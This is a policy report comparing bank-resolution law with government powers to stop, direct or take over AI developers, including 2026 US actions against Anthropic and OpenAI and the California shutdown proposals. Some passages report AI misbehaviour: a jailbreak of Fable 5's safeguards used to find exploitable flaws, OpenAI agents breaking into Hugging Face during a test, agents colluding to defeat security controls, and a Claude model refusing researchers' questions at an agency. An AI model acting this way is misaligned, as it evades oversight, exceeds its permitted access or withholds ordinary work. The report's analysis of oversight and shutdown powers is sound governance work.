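The cases are weaker evidence on the other parts of the objection. British Steel was losing money, Rosneft Deutschland feared insolvency, and Gazprom Germania's supposed buyer wanted to liquidate it. In each case the government and most of the employees wanted production to continue. When the German chancellor announced the Rosneft trusteeship, he told the workers at Schwedt that it protected them (Bundesregierung, *Federal Government places Rosneft Deutschland under trust management*). A government that had just stopped an AI project would find it hard to tell the researchers the same thing.

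The owners in all four cases were also Russian or Chinese, which made the takeovers much easier to defend at home. If the US government took over a listed American developer, it would impose losses on domestic investors, including pension funds. But it would be less likely to face retaliation from an owner's home country, which hurt Gazprom Germania and Nexperia.

### What bank law still offers

Defenders of the template can point out that bank law does not require proof of insolvency either. Title II and the European rules both let officials act on a forecast of failure. Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements when FINMA declared it no longer viable, and Banco Popular's shareholders lost everything on the basis of a very rough valuation.

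The bank precedent supports taking control on the basis of a forecast, but it only partly settles the question of compensation. Bank authorities predict that a firm will fail and that its shares will become worthless. A finding that an AI model is dangerous is a prediction of harm to other people, and the company may stay profitable while it causes that harm. The prediction therefore justifies taking control of the company, but not doing so without compensating its shareholders.

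Most of the procedure can also be used for firms that are not failing, because those parts do not depend on losses. The law can name an authority in advance, require written findings, provide fast court review and set an end date. Germany already had a suitable law and agency in April 2022, and the agency's experience with Gazprom Germania helped when it took control of Rosneft Deutschland. Britain needed a new statute, which Parliament had one day to examine. Judges could test the written reasons for the Rosneft order, but a six-month review is too slow for a company whose staff can leave in a week.

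The end date needs the most attention, since Germany's six-month trusteeship has become open-ended. Title II generally ends a receivership after three years, with up to two one-year extensions. Officials seem to find it easier to renew control than to decide what comes next, so an AI law could set a much shorter limit and require a new legislative vote to extend it.

### Three kinds of event

How well the template fits depends on why the state is acting.

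| | Insolvency | Serious safety failure | Dangerous capability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Accounts and cash forecasts | Incidents, logs and failed inspections | Capability tests, which experts may dispute |
| Owners' shares | Worth little | Probably worth less than before, but not worthless | Possibly worth more than ever |
| What the state wants | The service to continue | Some services to continue and others to stop | The model switched off or securely held |
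| Staff | Many want the business to survive | Some will stay to fix the fault | Many may see no reason for the takeover |
| Fit with bank law | Good | Partial | Poor, except for the procedure |

For an insolvent developer, a legislature could adopt most of the bank rules with changes for computing contracts and staff.

After a safety failure, the German trusteeship is a better model than receivership. The state would take over the owners' votes and the managers' powers while the owners kept their shares, and it would return control once inspectors confirmed that the fault had been corrected. If the company became insolvent during the trusteeship, officials could switch to the bank rules, much as Germany did with SEFE.

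If a developer has merely built a very capable system and kept it secure, the state should start with narrower powers, such as a veto on release or custody of the weights. The Cairo Review article predicts that the United States will move in stages in any case, starting with better information, then conditions on release, then closer work with the armed forces, with a formal takeover only if these steps fail or a crisis occurs. It argues that China also has reason for restraint. Beijing could compel a laboratory to cooperate more easily than Washington could, but a laboratory that lost its best researchers might fall behind even with privileged access to the state's computers.

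## Proposals for technology and AI firms, 2018 to 2026

Legal scholars began adapting bank law to technology companies before AI developers were large enough to matter to the wider economy. They wrote about social networks, search engines and cloud companies, and most worried about what would happen if one of these services disappeared.

### From social networks to the cloud

Packin (2018) proposed in *Too-Big-To-Fail 2.0?* that some digital companies should count as "Critical Service Providers". These companies would have to manage their risks more carefully, and government and industry would jointly supervise them.

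In *What if Facebook goes down?*, Öhman and Aggarwal (2020) introduced the term "systemically important technological institution" (SITI), which later writers use. They thought Facebook was very unlikely to become insolvent. They worried more that it would close its main platform after losing too many profitable users, while poorer countries still depended on it. Friendster, an early social network, lost users rapidly in North America while growing fast in South East Asia. In Laos, Facebook served as something close to the whole web.

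Öhman and Aggarwal suggested a regulator that could order a company to keep essential services running or help move them to another provider. Companies would also have to plan for their own failure. But Öhman and Aggarwal described the regulator's powers as part of an insolvency regime, so it is unclear whether they would apply if Facebook decided to close while solvent.

Werbach and Zaring's *Systemically Important Technology*, a Texas Law Review article that they circulated in 2022, has a more detailed design. It copies the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of American regulators that looks for threats to the financial system. A Technology Stability Oversight Council, or TechSOC, would designate companies by their size, their connections to other firms and how easily customers could replace them. It would first apply a simple numerical threshold, then request information, then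 let the company argue against designation. This last step can be slow, as when the financial council proposed to designate the insurer MetLife and received more than 21,000 pages from it.

Under Werbach and Zaring's proposal, designated companies would run emergency drills, write living wills and keep a "rainy day" fund for repairs after a disaster. Werbach and Zaring would look at cloud companies and obscure suppliers before Facebook, because losing updates from friends is less serious than losing access to money. They cite a RAND model in which a 1 percent fall in the revenue of GoDaddy, which registers internet addresses, costs the economy $4 billion. They put GoDaddy's annual revenue at $220 million, so the modeled loss is about 1,800 times the lost revenue, which is hard to believe. Actual outages are better evidence. In June 2021, a failure at Fastly, a little-known company that helps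 deliver web pages, took down British government sites used to book Covid tests.

Ram Mohan and Muralidhar (2023), in *Conceptualizing ‘Systemically Important Technological Institutions’ as Too Big to Fail Entities*, reported that no country had attempted a special insolvency regime for large technology companies. They see such a regime as the last line of defence, since supervision does not always prevent failures. Werbach and Zaring did not propose a receiver for such failures.

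In *On the Systemic Importance of Digital Platforms*, Sain Jones and Samples (2022) object to the focus on failure. They point out that the Dodd-Frank Act lets regulators designate a sound financial company if its ongoing activities threaten stability. A similar rule could cover a healthy AI developer, but designation only brings closer supervision, so officials would still need a separate power to take the company over.

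### Whether AI firms are too big to fail

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "federal backstop" for the company's finances. Sam Altman backed away from the idea, and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be no bailout.

Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI benefits from seeming too big to fail even if it is never rescued. The impression reassures investors and partners and makes politicians hesitant to withdraw their support for the industry. It comes from the importance of AI shares to the stock market, OpenAI's many deals with companies and foreign governments, and the strategic value of AI.

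Leicht nevertheless doubts that the government would pay. It rescued the carmakers in 2008 and 2009 to save jobs in politically important states, and Lockheed in 1971 because the armed forces needed it. OpenAI employs few people, and a crash would make its claims to strategic importance less convincing. Other companies could reuse its data centres and chips, and many of its commitments were for equipment that nobody had built yet. AI is also unpopular, so a bailout could lose politicians votes.

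Leicht's point about reuse has weakened as developers such as Anthropic have signed larger computing contracts, most of which they can't cancel. A new tenant might take over an empty data centre at half the rent, but lenders who counted on the full rent would still lose money. Leicht's other points are mainly reasons not to save the shareholders. Resolution laws are meant for cases where a government lets the shareholders lose everything but still needs to keep a service running, as it could with a model used by hospitals and banks.

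### A receiver for failed laboratories

*The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a proposal for banks and technology companies from the think tank New Consensus, assumes that politicians will bail firms out if the law gives politicians no other option. For technology, it would create a Federal Digital Infrastructure Corporation, or FDIC-Tech, and a council called TechSOC to designate the companies it covers.

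If a designated company failed, FDIC-Tech could remove its managers and run it as a bridge company, with powers like those in Title II. It could issue "preservation orders" that forbid anyone to delete model weights, code or data. These would override contracts that require deletion on insolvency, and any "kill switch" the company had built. The government would take on the senior debt and all the shares. Existing shareholders would get nothing, and executives could lose bonuses from the previous five years.

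The company would then become a permanent public body. A failed AI laboratory would become a research institute modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Scientists, civil society groups, government and staff would sit on its board, and academic and non-profit researchers would get access to its model weights under safety rules. A failed cloud company would become a public utility that sold computing at regulated prices and gave researchers a discount.

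New Consensus is inconsistent about when its proposed FDIC-Tech could step in. It describes FDIC-Tech as a receiver for "insolvent" companies, but elsewhere lets it act when a company is "failing or likely to fail", the European test for banks. Both tests concern financial failure, but the second would let officials act before a company became insolvent.

The price rule is stricter than anything in bank law. The government would value physical assets at their current resale price, add the value of patents and software that have already earned revenue, and subtract the debts. It would pay nothing for goodwill or expected growth. Suppose a laboratory has run out of cash. Its chips cost $40 billion but would now sell for $12 billion, its released software is worth $8 billion, and it owes $25 billion. The result is minus $5 billion, so the shareholders get nothing.

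Suppose the laboratory also has a finished but unreleased model, for which a competitor would pay $30 billion. The formula values this model at zero because it has never earned anything. A liquidator could have sold it, repaid every creditor and returned $25 billion to the shareholders. The rule would therefore break the principle that nobody should do worse than in an ordinary liquidation, and the shareholders would have a strong case for compensation.

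The weakest premise of the New Consensus proposal is that it would cost taxpayers nothing. A tax on advanced chips and large training runs would help pay for it, along with premiums from designated companies, but New Consensus gives no rates or totals for these. It expects its bank levy, a 0.05 percent charge on the largest banks' deposits, to raise $15 billion to $20 billion a year. Raising even $15 billion would require $30 trillion of deposits, far more than all American banks hold.

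Even a levy set at a sensible rate might not raise enough in a crash. The FDIC can spread a loss over thousands of banks, but a few AI companies would pay most of this levy, and they share suppliers, lenders and investors. If one failed because the AI boom had ended, the others would probably be short of money too. The new institute would also have to pay for computing every month, and it could not cover a bill the size of Anthropic's if it had given up most commercial sales.

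### Safety buffers for working laboratories

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from a different part of bank law, the rules that limit risks building up across many banks at once. It proposes a "macro-prudential early warning and response system" (MEWRS) covering models that developers use inside their own companies. These are often the most capable versions, and most regulation applies only once a company releases a product.

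Developers and outside testers would report dangerous capabilities, thefts and signs of lost control to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a team of specialists with a response plan ready. The coordinator could also notice if the same method of defeating safeguards worked at two laboratories, a pattern neither laboratory could detect on its own.

Mehta adapts six bank rules:

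| Bank rule | Version for AI |
|---|---|
| Riskier assets require more capital | Riskier uses of a model require more testing, audits and restrictions |
| The most important banks face stricter rules | "Systemically important AI institutions" face stricter rules |
| Banks hold extra capital during credit booms | Requirements tighten when capabilities rise quickly and relax when progress slows |
| Banks publish their risks in a standard format | Developers publish their computing use, safety results and number of incidents |
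| Banks write living wills | Developers write plans for retiring a model or shutting it down in an emergency |
| Central banks employ technical experts | A government unit employs machine learning experts who can check developers' claims |

The living will has changed the most from its banking form. Mehta's version plans for the end of a model rather than the end of the company, and it assumes that the company will continue to operate.

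The main measure of risk is "effective compute-at-risk", or ECAR, which estimates how much damage a model could do if it behaved badly:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. *A* is the model's autonomy, scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry. *R* is the model's reach, scored in the same way, based on how many users and other systems it could affect.

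Mehta's example is a research agent with *C* = 3 × 10²⁶, *A* = 0.70 and *R* = 0.15, which gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the laboratory has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so its autonomy (*A*) could be as high as 0.85 and its reach (*R*) as high as 0.25. The coordinator uses these higher figures and gets 6.4 × 10²⁵. The partial disclosure therefore moves the agent into the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵ in the example.

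Two other measures are how long experts have spent trying to break the model and how reliably it behaves safely under pressure. Testing by the company's own staff counts for less, so in the example 1,680 hours of work count as only 588, below the minimum of 1,000. The laboratory would have to cut the agent off from most outside networks, stop it from changing production software until an audit, and let outsiders test it. These measures normally follow recent trends, but the coordinator could tighten the restrictions at once if a model crossed a danger threshold declared in advance.

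The formula is flawed because it measures autonomy and reach relative to the rest of the industry. If a competitor deploys a model with twice the reach of the previous leader, the research agent's reach score halves, its higher estimate falls to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and it leaves the strictest tier although nobody has changed it. A model does not become safer because another company has built something riskier, though the moving reference point does help to rank developers, and Mehta considers it an advantage. The same problem affects the index for detecting industry-wide surges, which relies heavily on these scores. If every model became twice as autonomous, none of the autonomy scores would change. Scoring models against a fixed reference year would avoid this.

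Mehta acknowledges other limits. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet, but capability has no equivalent accounts, and outsiders have no market price to show them that a laboratory has become riskier. Capabilities can change within weeks, which leaves supervisors little time to think. A central bank can act as lender of last resort to everyone in a panic, but nobody has a comparable remedy once a model that works against its developers' intentions has spread. Mehta accepts that the numbers could create false confidence, and proposes to test them in exercises before anyone relies on them.

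The coordinator could also abuse its power by using safety reports to spy on laboratories, demanding hidden access to their models, or punishing companies that had fallen out of political favour. Mehta suggests legal limits on how officials use the reports, a ban on collecting weights or user data, court review, and an expiry date after which the system would lapse unless the legislature renewed it. These safeguards matter even though the system would begin as a voluntary pilot, because a later government could make it compulsory.

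The plan assumes that the major laboratories will comply voluntarily, which is the assumption most likely to fail in an emergency. It does not cover laboratories that refuse, leaving them to future work.

### The developer that neither proposal could take over

| | Won't Get Fooled Again Act | MEWRS |
|---|---|---|
| Event covered | The financial failure of an important technology company | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and risks that several developers share |
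| Trigger | Insolvency, or a finding that the company is likely to fail | Recent trends in the risk measures, or a model crossing a danger threshold |
| Authority | FDIC-Tech, once a council has designated the company | A government coordinator, at first without legal powers |
| Powers | Replace managers, freeze assets, cancel shares and convert the company | Isolate a model, limit its tools and users, and require audits |
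| Funding | A computing tax and premiums from designated companies | No levy or fund; developers pay for their own safeguards |
| Exit | None, because the company stays public | Restrictions ease after better test results or when progress slows |

The profitable developer in the earlier example has a model that can attack power grids, and intruders have reached its servers twice. FDIC-Tech could do nothing, because the company pays its bills. The MEWRS coordinator would see the danger and call for the model to be isolated. If the managers refused, or agreed but then failed to secure the weights, nobody could replace the managers.

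One remedy is to let evidence like Mehta's trigger the appointment of a receiver like FDIC-Tech, but several of the receiver's powers would need to change. American courts usually measure compensation by market value, so the owners of a solvent company could sue for an enormous sum if they received only the asset-based price. Preservation orders would stop managers from destroying evidence, but officials would also need the power to delete surplus copies of the weights. Giving outside researchers access would create more copies of a model that the state was trying to contain.

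Permanent state ownership would be the hardest part to justify. The shareholders of an insolvent laboratory have little left to recover, but a solvent developer might fix its security within a few months. If the state kept the company anyway, its managers would have less reason to cooperate with the repairs and more reason to hide the next breach.

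## United States interventions in AI developers in 2026

No American law in 2026 let the government take over an AI developer. But officials restricted what Anthropic and OpenAI could sell, and to whom, using procurement law, export law and, in OpenAI's case, a request.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

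On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that he threatened to exclude the company from government work as a "supply chain risk", or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The Act, passed in 1950, lets the President direct private production for national defence. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

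The administration appears never to have used the Defense Production Act, which would have come closer to a takeover because the government would have dictated what a private company supplied. Instead, on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave some of them six months to switch. About an hour later Hegseth barred any company that did business with the armed forces from doing any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two different statutes.

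Hegseth's ban ordered Anthropic's suppliers and trading partners to stop doing business with the company, whereas a stay in bank resolution temporarily prevents a failing bank's counterparties from terminating their contracts. Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all hold defence contracts, so literal enforcement of the ban could have shut the company down.

On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. It found that officials had breached the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. It also held that Anthropic did not fit the first statute, section 3252 of title 10, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage military systems. Anthropic cannot see or change its models once the department has them. The government's whole justification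 was a four-page memorandum that an official wrote after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. On 4 March, the day after the designation, the same official emailed Anthropic's chief executive to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute, section 4713 of title 41, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the majority did not require a hostile motive. The majority thought that Anthropic's training of Claude could limit military operations even if the company did nothing to a model after delivering it. It also accepted that the department had skipped mandatory steps but called this harmless. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of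 Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The California court had given the refusal little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem.

Both rulings stand for now because they concern different statutes. The department may keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, but an injunction blocks the wider ban. Contractors need not remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought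 the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A takeover law would have to settle whether the government must show that a developer had bad intent, the question that divided these courts. It probably should not require this, since a careless developer can be as dangerous as a hostile one. But without that requirement, the law would need some other limit to stop officials from using it against a company they merely dislike.

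### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order told agencies to create a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

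The order disclaims any power to require a licence or approval for a new model. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not use it to contest the classification of its model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that companies might come to treat the voluntary review as compulsory.

### The June export controls

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could restrict a model without the framework. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model, or the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's safety report on the two models, called a system card, is dated 9 June.

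Commerce acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In a letter to the department, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the Office of Rep. Liccardo called this a significant new use of the law. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, so the restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane reports in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

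According to Spencer Fane, the government acted because researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

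Access returned in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June Commerce allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored Fable worldwide.

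In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. It also installed a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's model-testing body, called the filter "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

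### GPT-5.6 and the missing framework

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and related models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had asked for this, and Sam Altman called it "bad news". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by the Center for American Progress. The think tank argues that OpenAI could hardly regard the request as voluntary two weeks after the action against Anthropic.

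The framework due on 1 August was not made public. The Center for American Progress says the administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it. On 3 August, five senators asked which standards and legal powers the government was using to restrict models, and how a company could challenge a restriction. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test. No takeover power covered that event.

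| | Exclusion of Anthropic | Executive Order 14409 | Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Limited release of GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Two procurement statutes | Presidential order; developers take part voluntarily | Export Control Reform Act | None; a request |
| Published criteria | Definitions of supply chain risk in the statutes | None; the benchmark is classified | None specific to AI models | None |
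| Notice | A three-day ultimatum, but no statement of reasons | 60 days to design the framework | About 90 minutes | Given in talks before the launch |
| Appeal | 30 days to appeal to the department; also the courts | None under the order | A licence application; very limited court review | None, though OpenAI could have refused |
| Effect on customers | Agencies dropped Claude, and contractors risked losing work if they kept it | None directly | All lost both models | Most waited 12 days |
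| How it ended | One designation struck down and one upheld; rehearing request pending in late November | Framework reportedly finished but not published | Withdrawn after 18 days | Broad release from July |

No similar restriction on a particular model seems to have become public between October and late November. The main developments in that period were in the Anthropic litigation.

### The June episode compared with a bank resolution

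The Commerce Department's action was closer to the narrower order that officials ought to try before a takeover. It was not itself a takeover, because the department never controlled Anthropic's managers, servers or model weights. The decision still had to go through much the same stages as a bank resolution.

Title II requires three bodies to agree. One department issued the letter in June, and the public does not know whether anyone else had to agree.

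Bank resolution officials must explain in writing why milder measures would fail. Commerce gave Anthropic no specific reasons and did not have to consider whether a filter would be enough. Anthropic produced a filter within 18 days, so Commerce might instead have set a deadline for it and left the models on sale. That would have been a poor choice only if the danger was urgent, and the published evidence does not establish that it was.

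Title II at least offers a quick court hearing, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Anthropic could have applied for a licence or brought a constitutional claim, but negotiating was probably faster. Title II also requires the government to explain itself to congressional leaders within a day. After the June letter, senators were still asking for the government's standards seven weeks later.

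No public plan existed for withdrawing a model from some users while keeping it running for others, so a restriction on foreigners also cut off Americans.

The June restrictions ended much sooner than most receiverships do, and Anthropic's shareholders kept their shares. But unlike a Title II receivership, Lutnick's right to restore the controls has no end date.

### What a plan would have changed

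If Anthropic had filed a resolution plan, as banks do, officials would have known beforehand that it could not separate foreign users from American ones within 90 minutes. They could then have given it more time or told it to build nationality checks in advance. The list of approved users took two weeks to appear. If officials had drawn it up earlier, hospitals and network security companies could have kept their access on the first evening. Axios reported that losing the models also weakened allies' cyber defences, so the list should have included some foreign organisations.

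The plan could also have named the employees who had to keep working on the models, since the June letter barred foreign staff from the systems that Anthropic was supposed to make safer. The plan could have set a criterion for ending the restriction, such as a figure that the filter had to reach in government tests, so that Anthropic did not have to negotiate the conditions while its best products were off the market.

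Amazon, Anthropic and the government could have followed an agreed plan and still disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was and whether a few software flaws justified withdrawing a product. If other companies' models could find the same flaws, restricting one developer did little to protect anyone. A plan also would not have removed the suspicion left by the February dispute, and officials could have ignored the plan, as the Swiss government did with its plan for Credit Suisse.

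### Flexible powers and their critics

When Anthropic announced an earlier Mythos model in April, no American regulator could have stopped its release. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* made this point that month and called for a legal power to pause releases, which Congress had still not created by June. Officials who believed that a model on sale to the public could help attackers had to use an existing law or leave the model alone. Rigid criteria might also have missed a new kind of bypass.

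Fortune reported that Lutnick described the June controls as two weeks of work with Anthropic to bring Fable into "alignment" with American interests. The controls did produce a better filter. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued about the February dispute that the armed forces need certainty from a supplier they depend on. That is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, which the California court agreed it may do, but it does not explain why a defence contractor should stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

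Critics object mainly to the secrecy and the lack of rules. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could give a political ally early access or hold back a competitor of a company his family had invested in. In a brief supporting Anthropic's request for a rehearing, 17 former national security officials said that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and found reasons afterwards (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The senators feared that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. AI companies also complained, and by July the Treasury Secretary was proposing an independent regulator, according to Claims Journal.

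The two sides are closer than this suggests. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process, and the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos in a similar way. The argument for flexibility is strongest in the first hours, when officials may have to act on a phone call, and much weaker after a week, by which time Commerce could have given Anthropic its reasons in writing and had someone outside the department check them.

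## Choosing and equipping an authority for AI

In June 2026 the Commerce Department could order Anthropic to restrict two models, but it could not have run them without the company's cooperation. The FDIC, by contrast, can take control of a failed bank and reopen it on Monday morning, because Congress gave it the legal power, staff, access and money to do so long before the bank failed.

### What the FDIC has ready

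When a regulator appoints the FDIC as receiver, the FDIC immediately acquires the powers of the bank's shareholders, directors and officers. It can sell the business or dismiss a manager without a vote.

The FDIC's resolution staff close banks as their regular job, and the small failures of ordinary years keep them in practice. The agency also sets its own pay scale, which helps it compete with banks for specialists. After 2008 it rehired retired employees and opened three temporary offices to handle hundreds of failures. Its examiners can enter any insured bank when they need to judge the risk to the insurance fund, even if another agency supervises the bank.

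Banks pay premiums into that fund, which also covers the FDIC's running costs, so the agency does not depend on an annual vote in Congress. For a takeover under Title II, the agency uses the Orderly Liquidation Fund, a Treasury account that stays empty until a firm fails. The FDIC then borrows from the Treasury.

For the first 30 days, the FDIC may owe no more than 10 percent of the total assets in the firm's latest accounts. After that, or sooner if the FDIC has finished its valuation, the limit is 90 percent of the fair value of the assets available for repayment. The Treasury and the FDIC must also agree on a repayment schedule before the higher limit applies. If a firm reported assets of $500 billion and the FDIC found that $300 billion was available for repayment, the FDIC could borrow up to $50 billion at first and $270 billion in total.

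The FDIC repays the Treasury as it sells assets, normally within five years. If the sales don't raise enough, the FDIC first recovers money from creditors who received more than a liquidation would have paid them, with some exceptions. It then charges other large financial companies according to their risk.

These limits would work badly after a safety takeover of an AI developer. Suppose the developer has assets of $200 billion and owes its suppliers $6 billion a month, about as much as Anthropic does. The first limit would be $20 billion, enough for a little over three months. If officials then withdrew the main model, the remaining assets might sell for only $30 billion. The second limit would be $27 billion in total, enough for about five more weeks. Officials could be tempted to put a dangerous model back on sale to raise money. The legislature could avoid this by setting a fixed sum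 and requiring a new vote to increase it. There are also too few large developers to repay the money reliably, which is the same problem as with the levy for the proposed FDIC-Tech.

### Why the supervisor should not be the receiver

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority decides whether a bank is failing, and a separate directorate of the Bank of England plans and carries out the resolution. Both are part of the Bank, so they can share information easily. The Treasury must agree before the Bank commits public money. Since 2025 the Bank has also been able to recapitalise a small failed bank with money from an industry levy.

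The euro area separates the jobs further, between the European Central Bank and the Single Resolution Board. The Board has a fund of about €80 billion that banks have paid into, but national authorities have to carry out its resolution schemes. This works when every country already has a trained authority, but an AI body would be much weaker if it had a plan and no one to carry it out.

European law requires separate staff and reporting lines for bank supervision and resolution because the two jobs create different incentives. Supervisors who let a bank keep operating may be slow to admit their mistake, while a receiver who will have to explain the losses may want to close a bank too early. In the United States, the FDIC does both jobs for some banks, as it did for Signature Bank.

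AI gives a further reason to separate the supervisor from the receiver. The people who test models need developers to tell them about faults that no outsider would find, and developers would probably be less open with an agency that could take over their company the same week. But few people know how to run a frontier model, and two public bodies would compete to hire them. The receiver could borrow the supervisor's engineers in an emergency, as long as those engineers took no part in deciding whether to start the takeover.

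### Stopping, directing and running

An authority might have three different powers over a developer. The first is to stop a model by ordering the company to halt training, internal use or sales. To do this, the authority needs evidence that a court will accept, an official on duty at all hours, and contacts at the data centres who can confirm that the model is off.

The authority could also direct the company's managers, for example to move the model weights or replace a faulty security system. It would need engineers who know the company's systems well enough to write sensible instructions, and regular access to check the results. The state may also end up paying, as it did at British Steel.

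If the authority runs the company, it replaces the managers. It must be able to act as receiver, sign contracts, pay staff and serve customers, and it needs cash from the first day. Most proposals made since September 2026 concern stopping a model, with some provision for directing the company.

### The California proposals

On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to recommend stronger safeguards. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cited agents that had worked together to defeat security controls and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI. Anthropic and OpenAI submitted proposals, which iXBT's *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* compares.

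Anthropic proposed on 15 October that the state attorney general could ask a court to suspend a model's release, internal use or further development. Independent assessors would first have to confirm a risk of catastrophic harm. A state-managed fund would pay them, so that they did not depend on the companies they assessed. Developers would also build "circuit breakers" that could cut off one agent, one customer or the whole model.

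In its letter of 20 October, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arose. It pointed out that no single button works for every system, since one emergency might call for stopping a training run and another for cutting an agent off from the network. Cloud companies and businesses that use the models would be responsible for the parts they control. OpenAI also warned that a developer can't always switch off copies of a model whose weights it has published.

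OpenAI's plan would make stopping faster, but a developer could still delay it by refusing to use the mechanism. Anthropic's plan deals with refusal, but the assessment and court application could take days. Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, because it had lost its two best models for 18 days after an unexplained letter in June.

The state's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November, goes further than either company. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could order an immediate stop on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order but would have to obey it in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed.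 The California Office of Emergency Services would then investigate.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the power would apply when a company refused to contain its system. Developers would have to show that they could shut down their models and report critical incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan notes that the report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable.

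*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. All of this needs legislation, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, according to *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (Newsroom America, 2026).

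California's order of events suits a freeze of a few days, because a developer can restart a model that officials stopped by mistake. Anthropic's idea is better for a longer stop, and the attorney general should have to persuade a judge within perhaps a week.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a similar argument to Congress on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Pacing the frontier would let the government block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026).

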